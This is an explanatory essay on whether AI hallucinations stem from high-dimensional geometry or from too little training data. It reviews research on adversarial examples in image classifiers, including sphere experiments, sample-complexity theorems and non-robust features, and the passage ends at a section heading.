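# Whether AI hallucination comes from high-dimensional statistics or from too little training data

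## What the question asks and where it came from

An AI hallucination is a false or unsupported output that the system presents with confidence. Researchers disagree about the cause. Two of the explanations trace back to a sentence in a Wired article by Louise Matsakis, published on 8 May 2019. Matsakis reported that some researchers regarded the errors described in the article as a high-dimensional statistical phenomenon, while others blamed training on too little data.

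The errors in question were adversarial examples, not chatbot mistakes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered very slightly so that an image classifier (a program that assigns labels to pictures) gets it wrong. Matsakis was covering an MIT study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). It offers a third explanation and mentions the other two as earlier work, "ranging from finite-sample overfitting to high-dimensional statistical phenomena". Overfitting means learning the quirks of a limited sample instead of the pattern behind it.

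Wikipedia's editors then put the two explanations into an article about hallucination in general. In iiab.live's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, a copy of that article from the spring of 2023, the sentence opens a general "Analysis" section, soon after an introduction about chatbots that invent revenue figures. In the first half of the sentence, researchers cited by Wired explain "adversarial hallucinations". In the second half, they "attributed hallucinations to insufficient training data", without the word "adversarial". A reader who wanted to know why ChatGPT makes things up would naturally have taken this as the answer. The editors have since moved the sentence. In LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, a copy of more recent text, it appears under "Object detection" with the same wording.

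Matsakis's article ran under a headline suggesting that AI may not hallucinate after all. MIT News quotes its central line: "When algorithms fall for an adversarial example, they're not hallucinating". The article later became a source for what causes hallucinations, even though it denied that these errors were hallucinations. Either hypothesis could still be right about language models, since an idea can hold outside the field it was designed for. But the key words have different meanings when applied to language models, so both hypotheses need restating before anyone can test them.

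### Two uses of one word

In a typical case from the earlier use, MIT students changed a photograph of four machine guns pixel by pixel, in ways that people could not see, until Google's Cloud Vision system labelled it as probably a helicopter (Morris, 2017, *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*). They had no access to the system's code and worked only from its outputs. They used the same method to make the system label a picture of skiers as a dog.

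The later use covers cases like an invented birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn.

The same word is used for both outputs, and both are confident and false, but they differ in two ways. The birthday question was ordinary and unaltered, while the gun photograph came from a deliberate search for a failure. Ilyas told MIT News for *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?* (2019) that research on adversarial examples is about the worst case, not the average one. The systems also had different information to work with. The altered photograph still showed four guns that any person could name, but the words "Adam Kalai"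 don't indicate a date, so the model had to rely on whatever usable trace of the date training had left, if any.

The word "confident" also means different things for classifiers and language models. A classifier gives a probability with its label. According to iiab.live, one rated the skiers 91% likely to be a dog. A language model that prints "03-07" shows the user no probability. Its answer sounds confident because it is stated without qualification, even though the model may have assigned that date a tiny probability.

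Researchers disagree about how to define hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines it as a confident incorrect response, which excludes "I don't know", and its audit found that only 35% of recent hallucination papers use the word that way. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) propose a broader definition, an inaccurate internal model of the world in a form that the user can observe. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, traces the word to machine translation research, where it meant fluent output detached from the source sentence, and concludes that no measurable definition yet exists.

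The choice of definition matters for the question of causes. The 2023 Wikipedia text defined a hallucination as a confident response that the training data do not seem to justify. This makes "too little training data" nearly true by definition, because a response counts as a hallucination only if the data fail to support it. If a hallucination is instead a confident output that is false or unsupported, the data hypothesis can be wrong, because a model may have had all the training data it needed and still have answered falsely.

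### How the two kinds of system learn

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. This makes it a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each independent value. To train the classifier, engineers start with a network whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are random. They feed it labelled pictures, measure how far its output is from the correct label, and adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. The procedure reduces labelling errors without specifying which aspects of a picture should matter.

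Between the pixels and the label, the network computes intermediate lists of numbers. Such a list is a representation, the form in which the network encodes the picture internally. In the simple two-label case that Ilyas and colleagues use, the last step is a weighted sum:

label = sign(b + Σ w·f(x))

Here x is the picture, each f(x) is one number in the representation, w is the weight on that number and b is a constant. A positive total gives one label and a negative total the other. An attack on the classifier succeeds if it pushes the total across zero.

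A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to make the text in the training collection more probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x from the collection. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.7 for a text given a probability of one half and 6.9 for a text given one in a thousand, so the largest penalties are for texts in the collection to which the model gave almost no probability. The formula doesn't measure whether a text is true, so it favours true statements only to the extent that the collection is true.

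This stage produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Post-training then tunes the model into an assistant, often partly to reduce hallucinations. It also affects whether the assistant abstains (answers "I don't know") or gives its best guess.

Calibration, another concept from statistics, comes up constantly. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. In the usual example, which Kalai and colleagues borrow, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model with no information about somebody's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If it then states a date picked from that distribution, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and the sentence will read just like a correct one about Einstein's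 birthday.

### What "high-dimensional" can refer to

In the debate that Wired covered, "high-dimensional" described the input. A picture has thousands of values, and an attacker can alter all of them at once, each by an amount too small to see. Ilyas and colleagues summarise the strong form of the argument as saying that, for certain distributions of data, any boundary between labels must run close to a large fraction of the inputs. No classifier for such data could then be safe from small alterations.

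Someone writing about language models may instead mean that the model's internal representation is high-dimensional. It too is a long list of numbers, and each concept the model uses corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of such lists. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. One concept can then partly activate another, which is called interference. Adding dimensions should reduce this interference, whereas for inputs, having many dimensions is supposed to cause the trouble.

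"High-dimensional" can also refer, more loosely, to the vast set of statements that a model could plausibly make. A question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. There are even more ways to get a dissertation title wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all wrong. The possibilities multiply when an answer contains several details. A short biography with ten blanks and a hundred plausible ways to fill each has 10^20 versions, of which one is true. Each blank is somewhat like a dimension, which may be why the term seems to fit, but the argument depends on the number of wrong answers, not on distances between points.

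### What "too little data" can refer to

The plainest reading of "too little training data" is that the whole training set is too small, as when a student has done too few exercises to learn the method. That idea was natural for image classifiers but sounds odd for language models. Brunello puts the training text of common small open models at 2 to 15 trillion tokens, compared with about 6 billion for all of Wikipedia. Wikipedia would therefore make up only about 0.3% of even a 2-trillion-token training set.

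A collection of that size can still lack a particular fact, or contain it only once. Einstein's birthday appears in many places and large models seldom get it wrong, but Kalai and colleagues observe that other people's birthdays may appear only in an obituary. Some facts cannot be in the collection at all, such as the contents of a private company's files or anything that happened after the collection closed. The total amount of data hardly matters for these gaps. Doubling the collection with more forum posts would help with a general shortage of data, but might not help a model learn a rarely mentioned birthday.

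A fact may also appear in the training data, even many times, but always in the same form. The usual example is the reversal curse, which Kalai and colleagues list among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have proposed. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail when a user asks about B and wants A. The equivalent for a classifier would be a thousand photographs of a chair, all from the front. Such data lacks variety, and more copies of the same sentence would not add any.

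### Which of these compete

Two explanations are rivals if they imply different outcomes from the same change. For image classifiers, the original two can differ on whether more training pictures would help. If every possible boundary must run close to most pictures, no number of extra pictures will protect a classifier, but if the problem is a shortage of pictures, a large enough collection will.

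High dimensionality and too little data can also be parts of the same explanation. Ilyas and colleagues describe a theoretical model, due to Schmidt and colleagues, in which one example is enough to learn a classifier that does well on ordinary inputs, but a classifier that also withstands small alterations to its inputs needs on the order of √d examples, where d is the dimension of the input. For 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55. In such a model, the data are too few because the dimension is high, so it makes little sense to ask which one is the cause.

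The two explanations for hallucination depend on each other. A large set of plausible answers does not produce errors by itself. There are far more ways to misspell a sentence than to spell it correctly, yet, as Kalai and colleagues point out, language models avoid spelling mistakes because spelling has a pattern they can learn from other sentences. A person's birthday follows no such pattern, so if it is missing or rare in the training data, the model can only guess. That guess is almost certainly wrong because there are so many possible dates, whereas a guess on a true-or-false question would be wrong only about half the time.

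Crowded representations and missing facts are competing explanations, at least for any single error. If a fact appears ten thousand times in the training text, in varied wording, and the model still gets it wrong, the fact's absence cannot be the cause, but interference might be. If the fact never appeared, the model had not stored it, so it could not have been crowded out. Across all of a model's errors, each explanation could account for some, and the dispute is then about how many.

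Crowding is harder to separate from a lack of varied forms. Crowding concerns the inside of the model, while a lack of varied forms concerns the training text. A fact that appears in only one form in that text might, for that reason, be encoded where only one kind of question can retrieve it, so evidence for either explanation would not count against the other.

The remaining argument, which "high-dimensional" originally referred to, is about inputs. It concerns pairs of points that lie very close together but receive different labels. The question about Kalai's birthday did not come from such a pair, because nobody started with a version that the model answered correctly and altered it slightly until the answer changed. Anyone who applies this argument to false statements has to say what corresponds to the small alteration.

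## High-dimensional geometry as the cause of adversarial errors

The original high-dimensional hypothesis holds that any boundary between labels must run close to most pictures, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every point in a region is close to the region's edge. The hypothesis would also explain why attackers quickly broke most of the defences that researchers kept proposing, the pattern that led Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) to ask *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*

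### Why almost everything is near an edge

In a three-dimensional ball, the outermost 0.1% of the radius holds about 0.3% of the volume. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (Dube, 2018) shows that in n dimensions, the outermost fraction α of the radius holds 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of the volume. In a ball of 3,072 dimensions, as many as a small colour picture has, the same 0.1% holds about 95% of the volume. A ball has the least surface for its volume, so points in any other shape of the same volume lie even nearer to the edge on average.

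Mathematicians call the general fact concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set covers at least half of the space, almost every point is in the set or within a short distance of it. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, enlarging a hemisphere by 0.1 raises its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. In 500 dimensions, the share rises to at least 94%, according to a bound that Shafahi and colleagues use, and enlarging by 0.2 raises it above 99.99%. The same bounds hold for a set of any shape that covers half the sphere, because a hemisphere grows the least.

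### The two-spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, tested this idea on a task with a known answer, because nobody can write down exactly which natural pictures show cats. Their data are points on two spheres with a common centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 always gives the correct answer.

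"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. After training on 50 million random points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The paper then searched for errors by starting from a random point, moving it in small steps that made the wrong label more probable, and returning it to its sphere after each step. The correct label of the resulting point is therefore known, and the point is as likely to occur in the data as any other. The search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and even the closest two of 10,000 are about 1.25 apart.

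The errors depended on the dimension. With circles in two dimensions, 100 training points were enough to train a network with no visible errors. The highest dimension in which the search found no errors was around 60.

It seems odd that errors can be too rare to turn up in 20 million tries and still lie close to almost every point. Gilmer and colleagues proved that on a sphere this has to happen. If a classifier labels a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

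Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a fraction p of its area below it. For 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33.

The proof uses the least harmful arrangement of errors. If errors must cover 1% of a sphere in 500 dimensions, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from all other points is a single round cap around a pole. A point's height is its coordinate along the axis through that pole. The squares of its 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. The heights of random points roughly follow a bell curve with that standard deviation. The top 1% of the curve starts 2.33 standard deviations up, so the cap extends from the pole, at height 1, down to a height of 0.10. Most of the surface is close to height zero, so a typical point is about 0.10 from the cap.

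For spheres of radius 1, the formula gives these average distances to the nearest error:

| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.010 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.012 |

In 500 dimensions, cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000,000 only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Colour pictures 32 and 224 pixels wide have more dimensions, and at the same error rates the nearest errors are much closer.

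Gilmer and colleagues also checked how close real networks come to this limit. They trained three kinds of network on training sets of five sizes and measured error rates and distances to the nearest error during training. All three kinds, including a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters, stayed close to the largest possible distance for their error rate. On this task, a network that makes any appreciable number of errors will have one close to almost every input, so adversarial examples need no explanation beyond why the network makes errors at all.

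### A network that more data cured

That remaining question is where training data come in. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network on the same spheres, one whose hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the coordinates, this quadratic network puts a point on the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates and the α's are coefficients that depend on the learned parameters. The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and to 1.69 on the outer one. The network is therefore perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.69, or about 0.59, and 1.

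With a fixed training set of one million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 1 in 100 billion. Yet most of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so the errors from coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient is outside the range. At radius 1 on an axis with a coefficient of 1.2, the sum is 1.2 and the network gives the wrong answer.

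They then trained the same network on 50 million points, using fresh ones at every step. Every coefficient ended up in the permitted range, and no adversarial examples remained.

This result is evidence against dimension being the whole cause. Both runs used the same spheres, the same 500 dimensions and the same network, yet more data removed the adversarial errors from the example that Gilmer and colleagues had built to show the effect of the geometry. The theorem still holds, because it limits how far away errors can be if there are any, but it does not imply that a classifier must make errors.

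However, the two-layer network had also trained on 50 million points and still had errors. Its boundary consists of flat pieces, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) that the number of flat regions such a network needs to separate two spheres can grow exponentially with the dimension. The quadratic network's boundary is an ellipsoid, so it can be an exact sphere. The training objective also played a part. When Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network at a perfect setting and continued training, adversarial errors had appeared by 1,000 steps, even though the average loss on test points was still falling.

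### Directions that lead away from the data

Each of the two spheres has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, and the errors in that experiment lay on the spheres themselves. A common view is that photographs instead lie on a data manifold, a thin region with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued that the important quantity is then the codimension, which is the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the manifold.

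A loop of wire is one-dimensional, so in a three-dimensional room its codimension is two. A classifier that has to withstand changes of size ε must give the right label everywhere within ε of the wire. This region is a three-dimensional tube, but the training examples all lie on the wire. Real pictures likewise lie on a manifold in a space with thousands of dimensions. Nearly every direction leads off that manifold, to points whose labels the training examples do not determine, so a classifier can label every real picture correctly and still mislabel points very close to each one.

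One response is adversarial training, in which engineers alter pictures to fool the classifier as it learns and train it to label them correctly. At best, this makes the classifier reliable within a small ball around each training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that, for a fixed number of examples, the share of the tube inside those balls falls towards zero as the codimension grows. One of their test cases has two squares, 20 units on a side and 2 units apart, with 450 training points. Balls of radius 1 around these points cover the squares completely. By their formula, if the squares lie in a 500-dimensional space, the same balls cover at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1.

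Their experiments fit this account. Ordinary networks trained on two circles, with 1,000 points on each, became steadily easier to fool as empty dimensions were added to the space. On the squares, adversarially trained networks still made errors well inside the radius they had been trained for. Increasing the number of points from 450 to 1,682 and then 6,498 made the networks more robust, especially in low codimension.

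The direction of the attacks is weaker evidence. In codimension 1, 88% of the alterations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 11% of random directions. In codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but almost any random direction would be that close to perpendicular.

A much simpler method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, gives each input the label of the closest training point. On the squares, with the same 450 training points, it labelled every attacked input correctly, whatever the codimension. A step straight off one square does not change which of that square's points is closest, and the other square stays further away until the step covers half the gap between them. High codimension therefore leaves room for errors but does not force them, and whether they occur depends on how a method labels the empty space between training points.

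### Theorems that cover every classifier

Other researchers tried to prove that no method could avoid adversarial errors. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derived upper limits on the robustness of every classifier, assuming that a smooth process generates the pictures from random numbers. Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that applies even to a classifier that makes no ordinary errors.

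They treat a picture as a point in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. Take any class whose label covers at most half of the cube, and draw a random picture from that class. Either the classifier already gets it wrong or an adversarial example lies within distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the peak density of the class relative to that of pictures spread evenly over the cube. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a typo in the original formula, and the version here includes that correction.

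If U is 1, a step of length 1 is enough to fool the classifier on more than 99% of pictures. A step of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour picture, changes each value by only about 0.018, or fewer than 5 of the 255 brightness levels. The formula contains no term for the training method or the amount of data, so if real classes of pictures had a small U, the geometric hypothesis would have been right.

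### Whether real pictures are spread out enough

U is 1 only for a class whose pixels are random and unrelated, like static on an untuned television. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, which confines each class to a tiny part of the cube and makes U enormous. The guaranteed probability then drops below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) contains an early form of this objection: most of a region's volume may be near its boundary, but if natural pictures all lie in the middle, the argument does not apply to them.

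Shafahi and colleagues themselves questioned the role of dimension with a thought experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. If each pixel is replaced with a block of four identical ones, the dimension quadruples but the pictures look the same. They proved that the best achievable robustness does not change meaningfully, because the distance needed to fool every classifier doubles, but so does the length of every picture when treated as a vector. They also compared the enlarged digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack. They concluded that the distribution of the data, not its dimension, is the primary cause of vulnerability.

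Classifiers also have much more room for improvement on digits than on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore does not explain why that network's errors are so close. A network with adversarial training made twice as many ordinary errors, but the estimated average distance to its errors was 5.0.

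In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that nearly all its pictures fit into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. If the classes are localized and well separated, a robust classifier does exist. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, which suggests to Pal and colleagues that natural pictures are localized.

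In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this by drawing the tightest box they could around all the pictures in a class, aligned with the main directions of variation, and writing its volume as exp(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. The cube theorem gives a meaningful bound only if λ is smaller than about π times the mean squared change per value in an attack. That mean squared change is typically 0.0001 or less, so λ is more than 2,000 times too large. The volumes are rough, since most of the pictures in each box were flipped, rotated or cropped copies of a few hundred originals, but it is hard to imagine the exponent being wrong by a factor of 2,000.

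The theorem's failure does not prove that a robust classifier for photographs exists, because localization is only a necessary condition for one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also consider the separation between real classes generally intractable to measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

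### The regions that networks label

A newer version of the hypothesis avoids the localization objection by considering all the inputs that a network labels "cat", which may fill much of the space even if real cat photographs fill almost none of it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) sampled such inputs by starting from random noise and altering it until a network was more than 90% confident of the label. For pictures with 3,072 values, the sampled inputs varied substantially in about 3,060 dimensions, while photographs from a single class varied in only 10 to 20. A second estimation method gave at least 500 dimensions for the region that the network assigns to a class.

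The inputs a network labels "cat" form a region with almost as many dimensions as the whole input space. Such a region passes close to every point, so every photograph of a dog has "cat" inputs nearby. If this explanation is right, networks with lower-dimensional regions should be harder to fool, and Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this across 18 networks.

Their comparison with human perception is uneven, because they measured the network's region by everything the network accepts, but the human region only by a collection of photographs. People would also accept a cat photograph with faint noise added in any direction, so the human region has full dimension too, although it is very thin in most directions. Their simplified mathematical model also doesn't explain how small real attacks are. In the model, raising the region's dimension to the maximum reduces its distance to a random point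 from about 22 units to about 7, but a standard attack on pictures of this size moves them by less than 2.

This version also gives training a larger role than the inevitability theorems do. A network may label noise as a cat because training on photographs alone never penalizes that error, not because the dimension of the space forces it to. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell described much the same gap in training.

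### What happens as pictures get larger

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested the effect of dimension directly. They took pictures of vegetable seeds and food, along with AI-generated images, and shrank each one to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They then trained 192 networks, each on a single size and some with defences, and measured the smallest alteration that fooled each network. Larger pictures were consistently easier to attack. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of pictures fell about 6-fold for food and more than 20-fold for generated images as the pictures got larger.

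The number of values per picture rises 39-fold between the smallest and largest sizes. If the networks were at the limit that the cube theorem sets for evenly spread classes, the total distance would stay about the same and the squared change per value would fall 39-fold. If the larger pictures were just enlargements, like the enlarged digits, the change per value need not fall. The measured drops are between these two results, so dimension has an effect that neither calculation predicts.

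Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry, the distribution of real pictures or the design of the networks. Too little data could also explain it. They used the same number of pictures at every size (4,500 for the seeds), so the number of training examples per dimension fell 39-fold as the pictures grew. Distinguishing the effect of geometry from that of too little data would require increasing the training set along with the resolution.

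## Two other explanations of adversarial errors: too little data and patterns people cannot see

Larger pictures may need more training examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many more for one simple task, the model mentioned earlier, in which robustness takes on the order of √d examples. This result is the strongest case for blaming adversarial errors on too little data, because it holds for every training method.

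### A task that needs one example or many

Each input in their model is a list of d numbers from one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The typical member of class +1 is a fixed list θ, whose values are about 1 in size. The typical member of class −1 is the same list with every sign reversed. Each input is the typical member of its class plus random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every value. Schmidt and colleagues set σ in proportion to the fourth root of d, so in high dimensions any single value is mostly noise.

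One example is still enough to learn an accurate classifier. For a training example x with label y, the classifier uses the list yx as its weights. It labels a new input by the sign of the weighted sum of the input's values. Each term in the sum is unreliable, but over thousands of values the signal adds up while most of the noise cancels out. With high probability, this classifier gets at least 99% of new inputs right.

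Now an attacker can change every value by up to ε. The weights came from one noisy example, so they are mostly noise. That does little harm on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can push each value against the sign of its weight, so that thousands of tiny changes all move the total the same way. An ε proportional to 1/d^(1/4) is enough to flip the answer.

Using the average of n training examples as the weights shrinks their noise by a factor of √n, which weakens the attack. For larger alterations, with ε up to ¼, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the averaged classifier makes at most 1% errors under attack once

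n ≥ c · ε² · √d

where c is a constant. They also proved that no other method can do much better. If n is below roughly ε²√d / log d, every learning method gets about half of the inputs wrong under attack, which is no improvement on always giving the same label.

The proof describes what anyone could know about the two classes after seeing n examples. When n is small, all they could know is two broad clouds of possible inputs, whose centres differ by less than 2ε in every value. An attacker can shift both clouds to the same place, making them indistinguishable. The same shift works against every classifier. Similarly, an alteration designed to fool one real network often fools others.

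### How high dimension makes data run short

A square colour picture 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many values as one 32 pixels wide. In this model, the number of examples a robust classifier needs grows with the square root of the number of values, so the larger size needs about seven times as many examples, and the data run short because the dimension is high.

But dimension matters less directly than the formula suggests. The number of examples needed for robustness is proportional to ε²σ². It grows with √d only because Schmidt and colleagues let the noise, σ, grow with the dimension, up to the highest level at which one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. If σ stays fixed while d rises, robust classification needs no more examples than before, and ordinary classification gets easier because the noise can cancel over more values. High dimension therefore creates the gap between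 ordinary accuracy and robustness by letting a classifier reach ordinary accuracy with few examples, so engineers can get an excellent test score long before they have enough data for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures may have much less noise than their model, which would make robustness easier to learn.

Their second model shows how much the type of data matters. Every value is either −1 or +1, like a black or white pixel, and matches the pattern for its class only slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and a classifier that takes a weighted sum again needs on the order of √d examples to withstand even small alterations. But a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it is robust after a single example in any dimension.

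### Robustness that does not carry over to new pictures

Schmidt and colleagues then looked for the same shortage in real pictures, using adversarial training. On MNIST digits, a network reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network learned to withstand attacks on essentially all of its training pictures but got only 47% of new ones right under attack, which was the best published result at the time. The same network got about 87% of unaltered test pictures right, so its failure to generalize was mainly in robustness.

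A shortage of data would produce this pattern. The theorems about high-dimensional geometry do not predict it, because they apply equally to the pictures a network trained on and new ones from the same source. If geometry prevented every classifier from resisting adversarial changes to most photographs, it would be odd for a network to resist them on nearly all of the 50,000 in its training set.

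Varying the size of the training set gave further support. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered pictures levelled off with far less training data than accuracy under attack did. Adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of training pictures needed for robustness on MNIST but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. Both results fit the second model, since MNIST digits are nearly black and white and CIFAR-10 photographs are not.

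### Pictures without labels

The extra data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that, in the first model of Schmidt and colleagues, one labelled example is enough for robustness if there are also on the order of d unlabelled ones. The typical members of the two classes lie at opposite ends of a line, so the inputs vary most in roughly the direction of that line. The method of Zhai, Cai and colleagues finds this direction from the unlabelled examples, then uses the labelled one to tell which end is +1. Ignoring constants, this replaces dozens of labelled examples of small colour pictures with one labelled example and thousands of unlabelled ones.

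Labels matter so little here for a more general reason. An attack succeeds either because the classifier was already wrong about the original picture or because the alteration changed its answer. Only detecting the first kind of failure requires a label. If a classifier identifies a picture as a truck and a nearly identical copy as a frog, engineers can train it to give both the same answer without knowing what the picture shows.

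Zhai and colleagues improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a method based on this idea. They also describe two studies from the same period, by Carmon and colleagues and by Uesato and colleagues, that used self-training, in which a network labels the extra pictures and those labels help train a robust network. Uesato and colleagues added unlabelled pictures from a collection called Tiny Images to CIFAR-10 and improved on the best robustness known at the time. This is stronger evidence than results from shrinking training sets, because it shows that the full CIFAR-10 training set was too small.

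### When more data makes things worse

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures somewhat. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in one simple setting. Two papers from 2020 describe conditions in which more data increases the loss of accuracy, although it might be expected to reduce it.

Both papers analyse classifiers that add up weighted clues. Each clue points to the correct label with average strength μ, and an attacker can shift it by up to ε. Robust training should use a clue only if its average strength in the training examples exceeds ε, because an attacker could reverse a weaker one.

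Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compared robust and standard classifiers on unaltered inputs. If a clue's real strength, μ, is greater than ε, the gap between the classifiers first widens and then closes as the training set grows. A small training set often makes a good clue look weaker than ε, so the robust classifier does not use it while the standard one already benefits from it. The robust classifier catches up once there are enough examples to show the clue's real strength, and it needs more of them the closer ε is to μ. With μ at 1, σ at 2 and ε at 0.9, the gap keeps widening up to at least 18 examples, and with ε at 0.99, up to at least 36.

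If μ is less than ε, the gap keeps widening as the training set grows. In a small training set, a weak clue may by chance look stronger than ε, so the robust classifier uses it. In a larger set, the clue no longer looks strong enough, so the robust classifier drops it, even though it would have helped with unaltered inputs.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that more data always lowers the robust classifier's own loss on unaltered inputs if ε is small compared with μ, and eventually raises it if ε is larger than μ. They also report a middle range, with ε slightly below μ, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again. That middle range is doubtful. It appears if the robust classifier treats a weak-looking clue as evidence for the opposite class, and Chen and colleagues' formula for the gap with unlimited data implies the same reversal.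 But under both papers' definition of robust training, the classifier does better to ignore such a clue, and the loss then falls steadily whenever μ is greater than ε.

In both papers, the loss that grows with more data is the loss on unaltered inputs, so neither shows that more data makes a classifier easier to fool. That loss grows without limit only if the attacker is strong enough to reverse a clue completely. The models are also much simpler than image networks, although Min and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments with linear regression and support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

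### Real patterns that break under attack

A clue that is helpful on average but weak enough for an attacker to reverse is what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful, non-robust feature. A feature is any number f(x) that a classifier can compute from a picture x, such as how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and define its usefulness for a label y of +1 or −1 as the average of

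y · f(x)

A useful feature has a positive average. It is also robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed alteration to every picture. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. If photographs contain many such textures, a small alteration can replace the texture of one class with that of another, and the network then misclassifies the picture because it correctly detects a predictive pattern that people do not notice.

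To test this, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the fragile patterns from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture, altered an unrelated picture until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the training picture. They then gave the altered picture the training picture's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these altered pictures was fairly accurate even under attack. When they repeated the procedure starting with an ordinary network instead, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

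Both new training sets had the same number of pictures and dimensions as the original, so neither number can explain why only one of them produced a robust network. However, adversarial training had already selected the patterns that survive attacks, and that training required the original data.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

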